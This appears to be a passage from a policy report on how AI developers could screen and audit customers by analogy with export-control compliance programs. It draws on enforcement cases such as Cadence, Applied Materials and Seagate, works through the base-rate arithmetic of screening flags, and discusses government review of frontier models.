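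Identity checks apply to fewer customers and give access to particular models. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that use its models through an API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Someone at the organization submits a government-issued ID from a supported country to gain access to some of the most advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder to open false accounts in bulk. The check establishes that a real person is behind the account, but not who owns the company or what it will do with the model's answers.

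Screening for trusted access also covers the customer's purpose. Finding a vulnerability is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it, so a classifier given only the request can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker. Anthropic has Fable's classifiers block these ambiguous requests, along with many that are probably harmless. A hospital's security team needs to make such requests, and knowing that the team sent them removes much of the doubt about their purpose.

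Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Mythos with fewer safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI has similar programs, including Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber. Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team, so that the safeguards interfere less with defensive work. Security researchers who need more permissive models have to apply separately.

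Of these checks, trusted access comes closest to what an exporter does, because the developer considers both the end user and the end use. It has the same weakness as an end-use statement, since a customer can claim a defensive purpose and then do something else. However, the developer can at least see the customer's requests, whereas a manufacturer rarely sees what happens to its servers after delivery.

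### The government's part in choosing recipients

Since June, the government has had a say in which customers developers choose for these models. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine a new model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later, and the annex of June 26 named the organizations that could use Mythos without a license. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms.

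On the day of the annex, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July.

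In August, the administration finalized a framework for reviewing new models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An exporter can look up its product on the Commerce Control List and the destination on the Country Chart before it takes an order, but a developer without access to the framework can't plan in the same way.

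### Objections

Critics of this secrecy worry most about favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favors large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, who were largely left out of the preview. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic has also asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification based on technical thresholds, which would at least let every developer know whether its models were covered.

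Nationality is a crude test of risk. The June order shut out allied governments' own security researchers but, as R Street points out, did not stop an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Approving organizations together with their foreign staff avoids the worst of these problems, but it favors people at well-known institutions. A freelance security researcher in Nairobi may have no organization to vouch for her.

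Better screening also requires collecting more information about people. Egan and Heim could rely on billing data to screen compute customers, but judging how someone uses a model may require reading what they typed. Anthropic already keeps customer data for 30 days when people use Fable, to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this has "real costs" with customers. Adding passport scans would put people's identities alongside records of their conversations. The best way to limit this is to ask for documents only from those who want the riskier capabilities and let everyone else use a model with stronger filters.

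None of these checks covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon report describes Fable finding, and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the capability he was worried about. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the August framework will exempt lower-cost open models.

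Anthropic replies that the Amazon report involved routine defensive work and that Mythos can do much more. If so, screening is worthwhile for capabilities that no downloadable model has yet, and the list of customers to vet should shrink as open models catch up. Strict screening may also send customers to open models sooner. According to a Lawfare article, after the June order a Japanese developer advertised its new model as free of "the risk of export controls", and the US defense contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to consider open weights.

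## Auditing the program and finding where screening fails

An AI company can put every check described so far into its manual and still serve forbidden customers, because its staff may skip the checks or lack the authority to act on them. Auditors look for these failures by comparing the manual with what employees do. BIS advises them to collect each unit's written procedures, interview employees at all levels about how they work, and review completed transactions. It recommends frequent small audits of single functions, such as recordkeeping, in addition to the annual audit of the whole ICP.

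BIS's 2017 guidelines include an audit module, a checklist that covers the eight elements. The company marks each item as in operation, to be added, to be revised or not applicable. Most items concern whether a procedure exists, so a company with a good manual could mark nearly all of them as in operation even if its compliance department did nothing. An AI company would learn more if its auditor used records to assess each item.

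### Turning the checklist into tests

The module includes holds on doubtful orders. To find out whether holds last, an auditor at an AI company could ask for a list of every large account that compliance staff tried to refuse or suspend in the past year, who made the final decision, and how long the customer kept access in the meantime. If sales managers reopened several of those accounts, compliance staff can't overrule sales in practice. An empty list is also suspicious at a company with thousands of business customers.

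BIS wants companies to record the screening of each transaction and auditors to sample the results. The auditor could take 50 flags that reviewers cleared and have a second reviewer decide them without seeing the first decision. Frequent disagreement would mean that the outcome depends on who reviews the flag. A file that contains only the words "false positive" is inadequate even if the decision was right, because nobody can check it.

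Existing customers need to be screened again because lists and owners change. An auditor can check whether any existing customers were added to the BIS Entity List during the year, and count the days between each one's listing and its loss of access. The auditor should also try those customers' old passwords and software keys, since closing an account in the sales database may not close it in other systems.

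The module has no separate item on auditing resellers, although it covers monitoring end users and other parties to a sale. AI companies would have to add one for resellers and for apps built on their models. The reseller's contract should let the AI company inspect the reseller's customer records, and the auditor should check whether the company has ever used that right.

The auditor can trace each confirmed violation to a decision on whether to tell the government, including who made the decision and why. BIS also wants auditors to have complete autonomy and no conflict of interest with the division they audit. It advises companies to audit their corrective actions within a year and to keep past reports, which show whether the same fault recurs.

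### Cadence: what employees knew

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95,312,000 for 61 violations. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans, worth about $45.3 million, to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military-supervised university that BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015. BIS did not list the alias until June 2022, so searching the list for the customer's name would have found nothing at the time of any of these transactions.

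Cadence's employees knew much more about the customer than the list showed. A few months after the university's listing, one employee warned colleagues by email to be careful what they called the customer. Technicians installed equipment on the university's grounds, and one described the site as a "military based campus". The customer database gave the address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the campus. In 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English". A finance executive treated this as a credit problem and suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and another $15.6 million in exports followed.

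Cadence's US legal team found the connection in September 2020, after a rule change led it to look more closely at customers. Cadence stopped the sales but then transferred software and chip designs from the old account to Phytium, which one employee called "the same customer", until an internal review stopped that too. Three other customers kept downloading software after Cadence terminated them for being on the Entity List. Most of the downloads were unusable without license keys, which Cadence had withheld.

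At an AI company, the account managers and the engineers who help customers connect to the model are the most likely to know who a customer really is. They need some training in what to report and an easy way to report it to compliance staff. For this reason, the trade consultant Ford recommends teaching engineering, finance and customer service staff about export rules. A banned customer may come back under another company's name, so the developer should compare the contact details, payment methods and patterns of use of new accounts with those of banned ones.

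### Applied Materials and Seagate: the misread rule

Applied Materials, which makes machines for manufacturing chips, had a compliance program and had applied for more than 1,100 BIS licenses. In September 2020, it received an is-informed letter requiring a license for certain sales to SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer. BIS later put SMIC on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, while the company waited for licenses, it partly built ion implanters (machines that embed charged atoms in silicon) in Massachusetts, sent them with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and shipped them to SMIC from there.

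Applied Materials' trade compliance group had concluded that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine met the group's checklist. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rule but still imposed a penalty of $252,500,300 for 56 violations, exactly twice the value of the equipment. It was the second-highest penalty in the agency's history, according to BIS (2026).

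The highest penalty was Seagate's $300 million, which BIS (2023) announced for 429 violations involving 7.4 million hard drives that Seagate had sold to the Chinese company Huawei for about $1.1 billion. Seagate maintained that its foreign-made drives were outside the EAR. Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) explains that BIS disagreed because Seagate made the drives with a laser inspection system that was itself subject to the EAR. Seagate's only two competitors had publicly stopped selling to Huawei, which should have made Seagate doubt its reading of the rules.

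An audit that only compared practice with procedure would have passed Applied Materials, since its staff followed a written checklist. Auditors therefore also have to check the legal reasoning behind the procedure. A compute provider could easily make a similar mistake with BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which leaves unclear whether to add up the computing power that several Chinese-owned customers rent. If the provider's lawyers decide to count each customer separately and its engineers build that into the software, every later rental will repeat the error. The provider should get an outside opinion or ask BIS in writing, though BIS's help may be getting harder to obtain. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

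### How many flags are false

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to forbidden users. Its screen catches 90 percent of the forbidden accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 90 forbidden accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct. If the same screen were used on 500 business customers, 5 of them forbidden, about half of its flags would be correct.

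| | All accounts | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Forbidden customers | 100 | 5 |
| True hits (average) | 90 | 4.5 |
| False alarms (average) | 9,999 | about 5 |
| Share of flags that are true | 0.9% | 48% |
| Review time at 15 minutes per flag | about 2,500 hours | about 2.4 hours |

Flags on business customers are more reliable because one in 100 of those customers is forbidden, compared with one in 10,000 accounts. The size of the group doesn't matter, since flags from a random 500 of the million accounts would be just as unreliable as flags from the full set. The company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags among all accounts to be true. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for every true hit will probably start clearing flags without much thought.

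Staff could instead use the 2,500 hours to review all 500 business customers, flagged or not, for five hours each. That is enough time to trace a customer's owners and ask about its plans, which might expose a forbidden customer that the screen missed. Full screening is therefore worthwhile where forbidden customers are concentrated or could do the most harm, as among large renters of computing power, resellers and applicants for trusted access.

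Ordinary accounts should get cheap automatic checks and rely on the model's own safeguards, with closer review if their use grows sharply. A second automatic check on flagged accounts, such as comparing dates of birth, would greatly reduce reviewers' work. If it also kept 90 percent of the true hits and only 1 percent of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 181 flags left, 81 of them true, and could finish in 45 hours. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a user with a good false identity may pass both. The company should also look for linked accounts, like those used in the distillation campaigns.

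Sampling works well for an exporter's orders but is almost useless for finding the forbidden accounts that such a screen misses. The screen clears about 990,000 accounts, including 10 forbidden ones, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing any of them. A better test is for the auditor to open 100 accounts for invented companies with false addresses or forbidden owners and count how many the AI company stops. If it stops 90, the true catch rate for such accounts is probably between 83 and 94 percent. The test covers only the tricks the auditor thought of. To cover the one used on Cadence, someone there would have had to think of an alias with a nearly correct address.

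### Do compliance programs reduce violations?

BIS recommends ICPs, and in its 2011 guidelines it based this advice on many years of "best practice" at companies with effective programs. It also acknowledged that a program is "not a guarantee" against violations. Studying successful programs can show what they have in common, but not how often companies with the same features failed, or how companies without a program would have done. Penalty cases have the opposite bias, because they include only companies that broke the rules and were caught.

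Counting known violations doesn't show whether an ICP works, because other violations remain hidden. If a company without an ICP commits 20 violations and discovers 2, while a similar company with an ICP commits 10 and discovers 8, the second company commits half as many violations but records four times as many. If it also reports them to BIS, the government's figures will make its program look harmful. Companies that adopt ICPs also tend to have more sensitive products and more foreign customers, so they would differ from other companies even if the programs had no effect.

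A convincing study would need a way to find violations without relying on the company's own program. The government could inspect randomly chosen shipments from companies with and without ICPs, or researchers could place the same suspicious test orders with both. An AI company could do something similar on its own by applying a new check to a random half of its applicants and planting test accounts in both halves.

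### Policing their own revenue

Under an ICP, the people who decide whether to turn a customer away work for the company that will lose the money. In 2016, a Cadence vice president complained that withholding new hardware from Central South CAD Center over a late payment was losing business to competitors. Cadence later sold the customer more than $43 million in products, and the vice president approved two of the deals. Applied Materials expected that losing SMIC would cost it more than $1 billion a year. AI companies face the same temptation to keep a large account when it turns out to have a doubtful owner.

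The government has little choice but to rely on companies, because they deal with customers it mostly does not see. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of enforcement at BIS, said the agency "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. The question is whether penalties, audits and credit for disclosure outweigh the sales companies lose by turning customers away.

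Strict liability makes carelessness expensive, as Applied Materials found, but the size of the penalty matters too. BIS put Seagate's fine at more than twice its estimated net profit from the sales. A company that expects a fine of twice its profit still gains on average from illegal sales if the chance of being caught is below one half. A fine of twice the sales value deters much more. At a profit margin of 25 percent, the sales lose money on average once that chance exceeds one in eight. These calculations leave out legal costs and the threat of losing export privileges, which both companies faced. Even so, Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes an official named Peters calling the current penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

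For cheap AI subscriptions, the fixed maximum penalty matters more. BIS's *Penalties* puts it at $374,474 per violation as of January 2025. A customer paying $200 a month brings in $2,400 a year, so a single violation could cost far more than the account is worth. The penalty applies only if serving the customer violates the EAR, and the dispute over Fable left that question open.

BIS ordered Cadence and Applied Materials to complete two internal audits each, using BIS's audit module, and to send it the results. The government sees the findings, but the company chooses who does the audit. An outside auditor would be more independent, but outside audits are still a weaker safeguard than they seem because the company would normally pay the auditor.

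Credit for disclosure gives companies a reason to report the violations they find, though a company that expects nobody to discover them may still keep quiet. The Justice Department noted that Cadence had cooperated but had not disclosed its violations voluntarily, and it reduced the fine by 20 percent, according to Mondaq's *ICYMI*. Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140.6 million, including the BIS penalty (Department of Justice, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, 2025). In June 2026, Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, after cooperating and agreeing to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei (Law360, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*).

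None of these pressures applies when an AI company screens customers only under its own policy, as Anthropic does with some of its ownership rules. A company that fails to enforce such a rule has not necessarily broken any law, and no agency will reduce a fine in return for reporting the failure. Customers and the public would have more reason to trust the policy if the company let an outside auditor plant test accounts and publish how many passed screening.
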